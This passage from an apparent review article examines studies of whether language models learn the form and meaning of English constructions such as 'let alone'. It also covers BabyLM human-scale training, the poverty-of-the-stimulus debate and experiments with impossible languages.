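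These results are a poor guide to what models in general can learn. The largest model originally tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers picked the adjectives at random, so many of the rules were ones nobody would state. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the test sentences as unnatural. Weissweiler and colleagues had warned that their own experiment could give only a lower bound on a model's understanding.

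Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on sentences with "so" and "that". In "I was so happy that I cried", happiness causes the crying. Without "so", the sentence means that the speaker was happy about crying, so the first sentence doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried". But "I was so happy that I was freed" does imply "I was happy that I was freed", because being freed causes the happiness in both.

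When the researchers asked whether the shorter sentence followed from the longer one, the models were right less than 10 per cent of the time for sentences like the first and about 90 per cent for sentences like the second, because they answered yes to nearly everything. In earlier work, BERT had also accepted almost any conclusion that reused the words of the original sentence. The models did somewhat better when they had to choose between two explanations, such as "I cried because I was so happy" and the reverse. GPT-4 was right about 55 to 61 per cent of the time when the adjective described the cause, and 79 per cent when it described the effect.

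Rozner and colleagues correctly sorted 98 per cent of sentences like these using word probabilities from RoBERTa, a far smaller model than GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore probably contained at least as much information about the construction but did not use it to answer the question. That is still a failure to understand the sentence, but it may need a different remedy than missing information would.

### "Let alone" and its relatives

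Scivetti and colleagues designed a test that relies on probabilities and uses more natural sentences. It covers four English expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Each joins two phrases and places them on a scale, usually with the second further along. Someone who says "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid" treats liking squid as less likely than liking shrimp.

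An earlier experiment on a model trained on a human-scale amount of text used sentences such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate". The colours don't suggest which crate is heavier, so a model could fail because the sentence gave no scale. Scivetti and colleagues instead used adjectives from four familiar scales, such as small to large and bad to good. They wrote 198 templates and filled them in to make about 3,500 pairs of sentences for each expression.

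In one pair, the first sentence is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". It can continue with "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one", which is plausible, or with the same sentence containing "harder", which is not. But a model that knows about rocks should prefer "easier" even if it has never encountered "let alone". The researchers therefore measured the preference twice, once after "let alone" and once after the same sentence with "or". For a first sentence $c$, the preference is a difference in surprisal:

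$$\Delta(c) = s(\text{implausible}\mid c) - s(\text{plausible}\mid c)$$

Here $s$ is the surprisal of the follow-up sentence after $c$. The model's accuracy is the proportion of the $k$ pairs in which the preference is stronger after the construction than after "or":

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\Delta_i(\text{construction}) > \Delta_i(\text{or})\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "let alone" the "easier" sentence has a surprisal of 18 and the "harder" sentence 23, a gap of 5. After "or", the figures are 19 and 22, a gap of 3. Since 5 is more than 3, the model gets this pair right. If the gap after "or" had been 6, the model would have got it wrong, even though "easier" had the lower surprisal both times. A gap of 3.1 after "let alone" would have counted as much as a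 gap of 10, so a high score shows that the construction nearly always has an effect in the right direction, though the effect may be small.

For the test of form, the researchers used three kinds of sentence that are fine with an ordinary conjunction but odd with "let alone", such as "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". They tested 36 models, and the table shows results for six, averaged over the four expressions. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on either test.

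| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 260 billion | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| BERT | 110 million | 3 billion | 84.9% | 49.6% |
| Ettin, next-token version | 400 million | 2 trillion | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 260 billion | 99.4% | 52.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 96.0% | 60.6% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

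Even the smallest models did well on form. Most models with fewer than roughly 400 million parameters scored near chance on meaning, and a few scored well below it. The smaller version of ModernBERT scored 99 per cent on form but 34 per cent on meaning, so "let alone" usually changed its predictions in the wrong direction.

Some models with more than 400 million parameters did not succeed, including OLMo 2 and the Pythia model with 410 million. Across all 36 models, larger ones tended to do better, and the amount of training text had no clear effect once the researchers took size into account. Yet the Ettin model in the table far outscored a Pythia model of the same size after training on about eight times as much text. Something other than size must matter, but the researchers can't tell what it is from this experiment because the model families differ in many ways.

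Scivetti and colleagues also state that human-scale models fail every test of meaning. But all 36 models in their list were trained on at least 3 billion tokens, 30 times the upper estimate for a child. The experiment with the coloured crates is more direct evidence, though it has the weakness they criticized. The claim is still probably true, since BERT performed at chance after training on 3 billion tokens. "Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text. At that rate, a learner would encounter it fewer than 300 times in 100 million tokens, whereas the Pythia models encountered it roughly 750,000 times.

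### When the construction contradicts common sense

A model could pass the test on the plausible pairs without having learned which of the two phrases "let alone" places higher on the scale. "Let alone" may merely signal that a comparison is coming, after which the model relies more heavily on what it has learned about rocks.

To rule this out, Scivetti and colleagues reversed the sentence to "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies, absurdly, that tiny rocks are harder to lift. If a model has learned the construction, it should assign "Lifting a tiny rock is harder" a higher probability, relative to "easier", after this sentence than after the version with "or". If it uses the shortcut, that relative probability should be lower after "let alone" than after "or".

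The researchers tested three models on these pairs, using copies saved at different stages of training. For the largest Pythia model, scores on the absurd sentences rose at about the same time as scores on the plausible ones and ended only somewhat lower. The two Ettin models relied more on common sense. Early in training, their scores on plausible sentences jumped several times while their scores on absurd ones stayed near chance until much later. Since the other 33 models were tested only on plausible sentences, some of their scores may also reflect reliance on common sense.

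All three models learned the form of these expressions long before the meaning. In the largest Pythia model, progress on meaning correlated with progress on a separate test of physical relations between objects (0.48), but not with progress on grammar. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models use much of the additional text to learn about the world, but the correlation doesn't show that one kind of learning causes the other.

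The largest Pythia model is a base model, so its success can't come from training on instructions or human ratings. Learning to predict text was enough to make it adjust its predictions to the meaning of "let alone", even where this conflicts with what it learned about rocks. That is good evidence that the model understands the construction's meaning, but not that its word "rock" refers to rocks or that it could work out a speaker's reason for using the construction. For example, a man who says he couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one, may be asking a friend to carry his suitcase.

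### A test of nine constructions

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara 2026) tested a wider range of constructions with about 43,000 pairs. Each pair follows a sentence such as "Mary bought John a gift" with a true and a false statement about its meaning. Here the true statement is "The one who gave the gift is Mary", and the false one names John instead. A model gets the pair right if it gives the true statement a higher probability. Other pairs concern whether someone "kicking at" a ball succeeded (the sentence leaves this unclear) or whether a man who "pushed his way into the room" did so with effort.

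A model could get many of these right by always choosing the first person named. Oba and Sugawara therefore also asked who received the gift, and swapped the names so that John bought it for Mary. Shortcuts were common in medium-sized models, which often scored very high on one question about a construction and very low on another. Oba and Sugawara also tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training. Its answers were close to random at first, then followed shortcuts, and later became more accurate. By 50 billion tokens, the model judged about 80 per cent of a set of grammatical phenomena correctly and improved little from there, but its scores on constructional meaning kept rising until the end of training.

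To check the answers, the researchers gave 896 of the items to native English speakers, three per item. The majority chose the intended answer 96.7 per cent of the time, but only 68 per cent of the time for sentences like "kicked at the ball". Larger Pythia models did better than smaller ones on most constructions but not on this one. That result shouldn't count against the models, because people disagree about the answers too.

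Human-scale models scored near chance overall. In the Pythia family, most scores began to rise around 1.4 billion parameters, but those for "let alone" and "the X-er, the Y-er" improved substantially only in the largest models. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, still failed on some constructions. Instruction tuning generally helped it with patterns like the double-object construction but lowered its scores on "let alone" and "the X-er, the Y-er".

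These results look worse than those of Scivetti and colleagues, but the two tests use different criteria. In *CxMP*, the model has to prefer the true statement outright, whereas in the paired-focus test the construction only has to shift the model's preference in the right direction. The "let alone" sentences in *CxMP* also compare people with names like Lisa and Emma, so the model can't use world knowledge to guess who is harder to help.

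GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly. Because OpenAI doesn't make its probabilities available, the researchers asked it which version was more likely. GPT-5 had also written the sentences, and the researchers kept only those that a language model judged to match their follow-ups. This may have excluded sentences that GPT-5 would have misread. The human judgements show that the answers are sound, but not how GPT-5 would have done on sentences from another source. GPT-5 is still the most capable model in any of these experiments on meaning, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones, so the failures of smaller and older models are not evidence about what current systems can do.

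A sentence with real words gives a model more clues than its construction alone. In "The lifeguard pulled the boy out of the water", the verb "pull" already suggests who moved whom. Oba and Sugawara therefore replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones and tested Llama 3.1 70B again. Its scores fell sharply, to slightly above chance. They fell less for constructions that contain a preposition such as "to" or "into", which the researchers kept.

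Oba and Sugawara say people can do better than this, citing a 2006 experiment with sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". The "moop" experiment that Goldberg describes also suggests that they can. But the people in those experiments answered different questions, so it isn't clear how much better they would have done on the *CxMP* items. Llama's result shows that it drew much of its interpretation from the words, but also that the pattern contributed something, since its scores remained above chance.

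### Sentences that look alike

Like the sentences with "so" and "that", some other constructions share a form but differ in meaning. "He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" both follow the sequence noun, verb, noun, adjective, but the hammering makes the metal flat, while the buying doesn't make the apples fresh. English speakers use their knowledge of hammering and shopping to choose between the two readings.

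In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots grasp what constructions mean. They used a natural language inference task, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first experiment had 435 items based on familiar constructions containing less familiar words. For example, "I brushed my hair smooth" implies that the brushing made the hair smooth. The second had 99 items based on sentences that resemble these constructions but have a different kind of meaning, such as one about an emperor who "buried scholars alive". A model that interpreted this like the brushing sentence would conclude that burial had brought the scholars to life.

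The table shows the proportion of correct answers without any examples in the prompt. Guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent.

| | Familiar constructions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Human | 90% | 83% |

On familiar constructions, GPT-4o and o1 did about as well as people. With three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 96 per cent. On sentences that only looked like these constructions, all the models did much worse, and examples didn't help GPT-4o. It labelled "I bought the apples fresh" as contradicting the statement that the apples were completely fresh before the purchase, as one would expect if it interpreted the sentence to mean that buying the apples had made them fresh.

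The human scores are less reliable than they appear, because they measure how often a second researcher on the project, and sometimes a third, agreed with the colleague who wrote the answers. In the first experiment, the team also revised the items until agreement reached 90 per cent. The 83 per cent for look-alikes means a trained linguist disagreed with about one answer in six. Still, these problems don't come close to explaining a score of 46 per cent.

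In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) tried to fix the failure with more training. They generated tens of thousands of inference items for the eight familiar constructions and trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on them. Llama 3.1 improved from 57 to 66 per cent on familiar constructions and from 33 to 39 per cent on look-alikes. A Mistral model improved from 49 to 63 per cent on familiar constructions and from 36 to 37 per cent on look-alikes.

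Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models relied on surface cues and did not learn what the constructions mean. But the training items covered only the familiar readings. A model that had learned perfectly that "hammered the metal flat" describes a result would be no better at interpreting "bought the apples fresh", and might even misread it more often. Training on both kinds of sentence would have better tested whether models can learn the difference. When Mackintosh and colleagues retested GPT-4o on the same look-alikes, it scored 64 per cent instead of 58, so scores on 99 items can shift by several points between studies.

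Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. They argue that a model learns a strong association between form and meaning from a pattern such as "made him angry", in which one verb dominates, and then applies that meaning to everything with the same form. They had no counts of the look-alikes and assumed that these were less common. That assumption is doubtful for some of their examples. "They're listening to the same podcast" and "I use a mouse with my left hand" are hardly more unusual than "Samsung flooded the market with advertising", one of the familiar sentences. Another possibility is that the statements about look-alikes were strange, since people rarely need to deny, for example, that burying someone brought him to life.

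### Extrapolation from training text

Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, offer a general explanation for this mixture of success and failure. On their account, the prompt directs the model towards relevant patterns from its training text, and the model extends those patterns to the case at hand, a process they call context-directed extrapolation. They reject both the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which just produce whatever words are likely to come next, and the view that large models reason as flexibly as people.

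One example is a prompt that reads "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The first two sums each add an extra 1, and models follow the pattern by answering 12 instead of 11. Another prompt defines an invented verb, "to plest", as "to be scared of", then says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they plested violence". Models can work out that "they" refers to the councilmen, which the models could not have learned from earlier uses of "plest".

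Bonial and colleagues told GPT-4o that an invented idiom, "winking at pringles", meant indulging in frivolity. The model could then explain that a meeting where everyone was "winking at a bunch of chips" was probably unproductive. GPT-4o and o1 had more trouble with sentences that combined two invented idioms, though people interpreted these sentences consistently. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial see this as the limit of extrapolation. They explain the look-alike results in the same way, saying that models extend the more frequent construction to sentences where it doesn't belong.

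The account is a reasonable description of these results, but it is hard to test. A model's success can be explained by enough relevant patterns in its training text, and its failure by too few. To make a prediction, someone would have to measure those patterns before testing the model. Some of the evidence is also weaker than Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial suggest. They say that BERT and its relatives failed on "the X-er, the Y-er" with invented words, but Weissweiler and colleagues used ordinary adjectives.

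A construction grammarian might also ask how extrapolation differs from what children do. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial describe a child who starts with frequent sentences such as "Mommy made me mad" and eventually understands "The dog barked me awake". They count this as true generalization because the child applies a construction to words never heard in it before. By that standard, a model that correctly interprets "I brushed my hair smooth" has generalized too, unless it had already encountered that sentence or one very like it. The child and the model then differ only in degree, in how far they can go from familiar examples and how well they detect that a familiar reading doesn't fit.

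In the paired-focus study, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues counted the four expressions in Pythia's training text, which allows a rough check on the role of frequency. "Never mind" occurs there about 800 times per billion tokens, but it often means "don't worry". In a sample from a large collection of American English, only 31 per cent of its uses were like "let alone". If the same proportion holds for Pythia's text, this use is less than a tenth as common as "let alone". Yet the largest Pythia model scored 96 per cent on "never mind" and 99 per cent on "let alone". Frequency made little difference to the model's final scores, although even the rarer construction would have appeared more than 60,000 times during training.

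## Training models on as much language as a child hears

The largest Pythia model was trained on more than 60,000 instances of "never mind" in the relevant sense, so its success is weak evidence about a learner who encounters such an expression a few hundred times. To study that learner, researchers train small models from scratch on text they have chosen. This design is stronger than testing a finished model. When GPT-5 interprets a sentence correctly, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training text contained something similar. An experimenter who controls the text can delete the instances of a construction, train a second model and compare the two. If nothing else differs, the deletion explains any difference in what the models learned. Wang and colleagues used this method in their experiment on preemption.

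### The BabyLM Challenge

Many human-scale models come from the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The first edition drew more than 30 submissions, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. The organizers provide a collection of text, which entrants may replace with their own. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, list what the current 100-million-word collection contains:

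- 28.4 million words from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations with children
- 25.5 million words of children's stories
- 21.8 million words of film and television subtitles
- 15.3 million words from the simplified English edition of Wikipedia
- about 8 million words of conversation from other sources

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, the 67 sets of minimal pairs that Zhang and colleagues also used. In the table, the winners' scores come from Bazin and colleagues, and the other figures come from *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026). Guessing would score 50 per cent. Twenty people who each judged 335 of the pairs scored roughly 90 per cent individually, and their combined judgements scored 96 per cent.

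| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner (ELC-BERT) | 80% | 85% |
| 2024 winner (GPT-BERT) | 81% | 86% |
| 2025 winners (a different model in each track) | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-BERT, at most ten passes | 72% | 79% |
| RecursiveGPT (2026), ten passes | 72% | 81% |

Scores fell in 2025, when a new rule limited models to ten passes through their training text. In the first two years, there had been no limit. GPT-BERT scored 7 to 9 points lower under the new rule, though the comparison isn't exact, because the later version also worked as a next-token model and the original combined next-token and masked-word training. Still, some of the early success with little text probably came from rereading it. Bazin and colleagues give GPT-BERT's score for 10 million words as 81 per cent in their text and 71 per cent in a table, and the lower figure is probably for the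 later version.

Larger models have no obvious advantage in grammar over smaller ones trained on the same human-scale amount of text. Gülbahar and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 1.22 billion parameters on 100 million words, and it scored 79.7 per cent on BLiMP. A model with 124 million parameters that passes its input through the same layer 24 times scored 80.1 per cent. With the smallest amounts of text, the biggest models fitted their training text more and more closely while their test scores levelled off or fell. Larger models did keep improving on a test of what properties things have, which depends more on remembering facts.

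The 2026 edition added a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million words. Earlier editions had separate tracks for training with images and for training through interaction with another model. The organizers merged these into the main tracks because few people entered them and the results were poor. No model trained with images beat the organizers' baselines, so adding pictures has not yet made up for the difference between a text collection and a child's surroundings. The tests now cover more than grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists comparisons with people's reading times and the ages at which children learn particular words.

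On 6 May 2026, the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Edman and Fraser's model, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. They improved on their baseline by 11 points, partly by having a large language model summarize the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Jumelet and colleagues had kept machine-written text out of their collections because it has fewer rare words and less varied sentences than the language children hear.

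The winning method in a separate Chinese competition was even less childlike. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* that the winner among 18 teams trained its model on the same text 60 times. The team also added 6.76 million words of facts, including how to write and pronounce Chinese characters, which children learn after they can talk. These competitions are a good way to find efficient training methods, but a winning method need not resemble anything a child does.

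### A rare pattern learned from common ones

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked whether a model could learn this pattern without encountering it. They found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances in the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, about one in 4,700. They trained some models on the complete collection and others on a version with those examples removed.

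For the test, they used 2,027 phrases that people had rated above 7 out of 10 for acceptability and that did not occur in the training text. A model had to prefer each phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Because these differ in length and some words are more common than others, Misra and Mahowald corrected the model's probabilities:

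$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_{\text{frequency}}(C)}$$

Here $C$ is the phrase, $n$ is its number of tokens, and $p_{\text{frequency}}$ is the probability it would have if each token appeared at its usual rate regardless of context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a beautiful five days" has a log probability of −20 from the model and −32 from frequency alone. The difference is 12, which divided by 4 tokens gives a score of 3. "A five beautiful days" contains the same words, so its frequency figure is also −32. If the model gives it −24, its score is 2, so the correct phrase scores higher.

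Models were right about 70 per cent of the time if they had seen the pattern and 47 per cent if they had not. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which treats the four comparisons as independent. But the same correct phrase takes part in all four, so a model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20 per cent of the time. Even by that standard, 47 per cent is a good score. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and far more training text, reached 83 per cent. A simple program that only counted sequences of up to four words got nothing right.

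To test whether any pattern with these words would be easy to learn, the researchers replaced the examples with a scrambled pattern, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version scored 37 per cent on the scrambled pattern and about 43 per cent on the real one, though they had seen only the scrambled one. They must have learned the real pattern from something else in English.

To find out how the models learned a pattern they had never seen, as in "a beautiful five days", Misra and Mahowald removed other kinds of sentence as well, and repeated some of the remaining text so that every model got the same amount. Two kinds that mattered treat a plural measurement as a single thing, as in "a few days" and "Five miles is a long way to go". There were about 63,000 of these. Another clue was that adjectives follow "a" or "an" nearly 15 times as often as numbers do, so "a beautiful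 five" is a more familiar beginning than "a five beautiful". When the researchers removed enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common in that position, the models gave the unseen pattern much lower scores. Removing the same amount of text at random did not have this effect, and neither did removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most like the missing pattern.

Seeing the pattern itself still helped. Removing related patterns did less damage to models that had seen it. Models also generalized better from 1,224 examples with varied adjectives and nouns than from 1,224 that repeated the same ones, and similar effects occur when people learn new patterns.

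A usage-based account needs this kind of learning, because if knowledge of language is a network of constructions, a learner should be able to work out a rare one from related, more common ones. The experiment shows that a learner with no built-in grammar, trained on as many words as a child hears, can extend what it knows to a pattern it has never encountered. It tested only the pattern's form, and it doesn't prove that the network exists. Misra and Mahowald say that their results also fit theories that derive rare patterns from common ones by rule.

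### "Let alone" without its meaning

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested models on both the form and the meaning of "let alone". They trained models with 97 million parameters on the same 100 million words, in which the phrase occurs fewer than 300 times. The form tests used changes that are acceptable with "and" but not with "let alone". For example, people can say "It is the red sunglasses and the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford", but not "It is the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford". A model passed an item only if the change lowered the sentence's score more with "let alone" than with "and" for both orders of the colours, so guessing would pass 25 per cent of items.

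In the test of meaning, the researchers gave the model the sentence "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses". The model had to favour "The black sunglasses are more expensive than the red sunglasses" over the reverse. Colour doesn't indicate price, so the model could only rely on "let alone". The researchers then repeated the experiment with parts of the training text removed.

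| Training text | Form: "not" removed | Form: two full clauses joined | Form: "It is ... that" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| Without "let alone" and three similar expressions | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| Also without "more than" and "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Without the word "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |

The models did very well on form, even when they had never seen "let alone". This resembles Misra and Mahowald's result, but it also raises a doubt about the test, because a model that passes without seeing the expression may be using what it learned about "let" and "alone" as separate words. Scivetti and colleagues think the models did combine what they had learned about the two words. They find this surprising from the standpoint of Construction Grammar, since neither word has its usual meaning in "let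 alone". The low scores without "let" are harder to interpret, because a person who had never seen the word would also have trouble with a sentence that contained it.

On the test of meaning, the models scored far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This could happen if "let alone" made a model favour one colour regardless of order, or made it more likely to repeat the colours in the order they had just appeared. In either case, the differences in score were tiny, and the models had learned nothing useful about which item was more expensive. GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent when asked to choose between the two statements, so the questions were answerable, although it had been instructed to pay attention to the "let alone" construction.

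Scivetti and colleagues see a problem for treating these models as constructionist learners, because most constructionist theories hold that people learn a construction's form and meaning together. The models learned the form without the meaning. They add that human learners don't show this asymmetry, but the experiment included no people, and it would be useful to know when children first understand "let alone". A child who hears it may also be looking at the two pairs of sunglasses and their price tags. The failure is strong evidence that this amount of text is not enough for this kind of model to learn the meaning. The tests on Pythia showed that larger models trained on far more text do learn it.

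### The poverty of the stimulus

"The boy who is singing can dance" becomes a question when "can" moves to the front: "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child might instead conclude that the first such verb moves, which would produce "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Both rules give the right answer for simple sentences like "The boy can dance". Chomsky used this example in 1971 for what linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus:

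1. The sentences that children hear are compatible with more than one rule.
2. Children nevertheless adopt the rule that depends on the structure of the sentence, not on the order of its words.
3. A learner without a bias towards structural rules would have no reason to do so.
4. So children are born with such a bias.

A human-scale model can test the third step, because nobody has given it a preference for structural rules. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on conversations from CHILDES. The researchers taught the networks to form questions from examples that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences for which the rules gave different answers. Both networks mostly moved the first verb. According to Bazin and colleagues, the transformer followed the structural rule 26 per cent of the time and an older kind of network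 15 per cent.

This clear failure supports the third step for learners that have only transcripts. But a child who hears "Can the boy who is singing dance?" can often tell that the speaker wants to know about the dancing, which makes it easier to see which verb has moved. The networks did not have this information.

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) tested the same networks on more complicated questions. In a question like "Which song did Anna write and Tom sing?", "which song" is the object of both "write" and "sing". If only one object is missing, as in "Which song did Anna write and Tom sing a hymn?", the sentence is ungrammatical. The transformer preferred the grammatical version 69 per cent of the time and the older network 21 per cent. On another construction with two missing objects, neither network did so more than 49 per cent of the time.

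The same three researchers and Imry Ziv later ran a larger test, reported in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026). They compared eight models, with training text ranging from 8.6 million tokens of conversation with children to the roughly 9 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.2 3B. Every model except Llama preferred the ungrammatical version in the great majority of pairs.

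Ziv and colleagues call their criterion extremely lenient because even a tiny preference for the grammatical version counted as success. But it was harsh in another way, because it ignored how common each word was. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", the grammatical continuation was "soon" and the ungrammatical one was "you", which is far more common after "annoy". Comparing each pair with a control sentence, as Scivetti and colleagues did with "and", would have corrected for this. The results show that the models' knowledge was too weak to overcome the difference in frequency, but they don't show that the models had none.

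Their third test concerned the word "that". English speakers say "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?", although they can say either "Who did you say Sue loves?" or "Who did you say that Sue loves?" Children get very little evidence for this restriction. In 11,308 utterances addressed to children, researchers found 159 questions like "Who did you say Sue loves?", 13 like "Who did you say loves Sue?", two like "Who did you say that Sue loves?" and none like "Who did you say that loves Sue?" A learner who relied on statistical preemption would have to learn the restriction from only those 13 questions, without also concluding from the 159 versus two that "Who did you say that Sue loves?" is forbidden. Again, all the models except Llama mostly chose wrongly. Ziv and colleagues note that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle the restriction, but they were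 trained on too much text for this to establish what a child could learn.

A fourth study suggests that the failures are not simply due to the lack of an innate grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, wrote 4,500 minimal pairs for four phenomena often cited in the debate. One is the contraction "wanna", which is fine in "Who do you wanna help?" but not in "Who do you wanna help you?" GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words of largely spoken language scored between 64 and 69 per cent, and on forming questions they did hardly better than chance. The researchers then gave models three kinds of learning bias, two of them specific to language. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four phenomena, though a different innate bias might.

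### How childlike the training is

Bazin and colleagues review these studies and conclude that they neither prove nor refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Part of their case is that no model trained on a human-scale amount of language consistently matches people on grammar, even though children process sentences much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Bazin and colleagues also object to how the models are trained. The 2024 winner was trained on the BabyLM collection, educational web pages and machine-written text, so only about 19 per cent of its words came from speech and 10 per cent from speech involving children. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category was trained on no speech to children. They also object to training models on the same text more than once.

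Training on text closer to what children hear doesn't reliably help either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, the same as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They also tied on a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the result. Bazin and colleagues argue that if models learned as children do, this kind of text should make a difference, and that the lack of a consistent effect suggests they learn differently.

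That inference is open to question. As Bazin and colleagues acknowledge, children of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn their language. If children can learn from different mixtures of speech, a model that does the same is not clearly unlike them. Results also differ on whether the mixture affects how well models learn. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models trained on the more childlike text beat those trained on Wikipedia by 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on the amount of text. The mixture may therefore affect scores on harder tests but not on BLiMP.

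The organizers have accepted some of the criticism. Child-oriented material rose from 39 per cent of the first BabyLM collection to 70 per cent of the second, according to Jumelet and colleagues. Choshen and colleagues still defend some rereading, but they agree that hundreds of repetitions are implausible, which is one reason for the limit of ten. They do not limit computation, because by some estimates a child's brain does more than any entry in the competition.

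These changes make the models somewhat better stand-ins for children, but the competition still lets entrants choose their own text. This criticism applies less to controlled experiments. Misra and Mahowald's models were trained on their text up to 20 times, but the comparison between models with and without "a beautiful five days" remains valid because both had the same advantage. The repetition does weaken the inference from these models to children.

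### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky and two co-authors raised another objection in 2023, writing that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, such a program could learn English perfectly without explaining why people speak languages like English and not others.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on artificially altered versions of it. In one version, part of each sentence ran backwards. In another, a marker that belonged with the verb appeared a fixed number of tokens later, so a learner had to count. The researchers measured how quickly each model's perplexity fell. Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions.

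Critics questioned both the languages and the conclusion. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues had no principled measure for ranking their languages from less to more impossible, and that nobody knows exactly which languages are impossible. A commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), points out that the models learned several of the altered languages easily and had real difficulty mainly with randomly shuffled words.

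Researchers also repeated the experiment in other languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models did not learn all real languages more easily than all impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models learned each real language about as easily as its altered versions, and often did better on the altered ones.

Ziv and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew, with these results:

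| Change to each sentence | Compared with the original language |
|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a random point | Harder in all three languages reported |
| Reverse the whole sentence | Easier in Italian |
| Swap the first and third words | Easier in all four languages |
| Put a marker three words after the verb, not directly after it | Harder in all three languages tested |

They also compared languages with one another, and backward Italian, Russian and Hebrew were all easier for a model than ordinary English. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the learner, which limits what this comparison shows. The researchers kept the 50,000 most common words in each language and replaced all others with a single "unknown" symbol. Russian has many more forms of each word than English, so its text probably contained more of these symbols, which would make it easier to predict.

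Comparisons within a language avoid this problem. Swapping the first and third words loses no information, because the swap can be reversed. The two versions would be equally predictable overall to a perfect predictor, so any difference in how well a model predicts them must come from how it learns. On this evidence, models share some human learning biases but not others. They had more trouble when a rule required counting, as one would expect of people, but they readily learned to swap words by position, which no known human language requires. So Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is wrong for some of these languages and nearly right for others.

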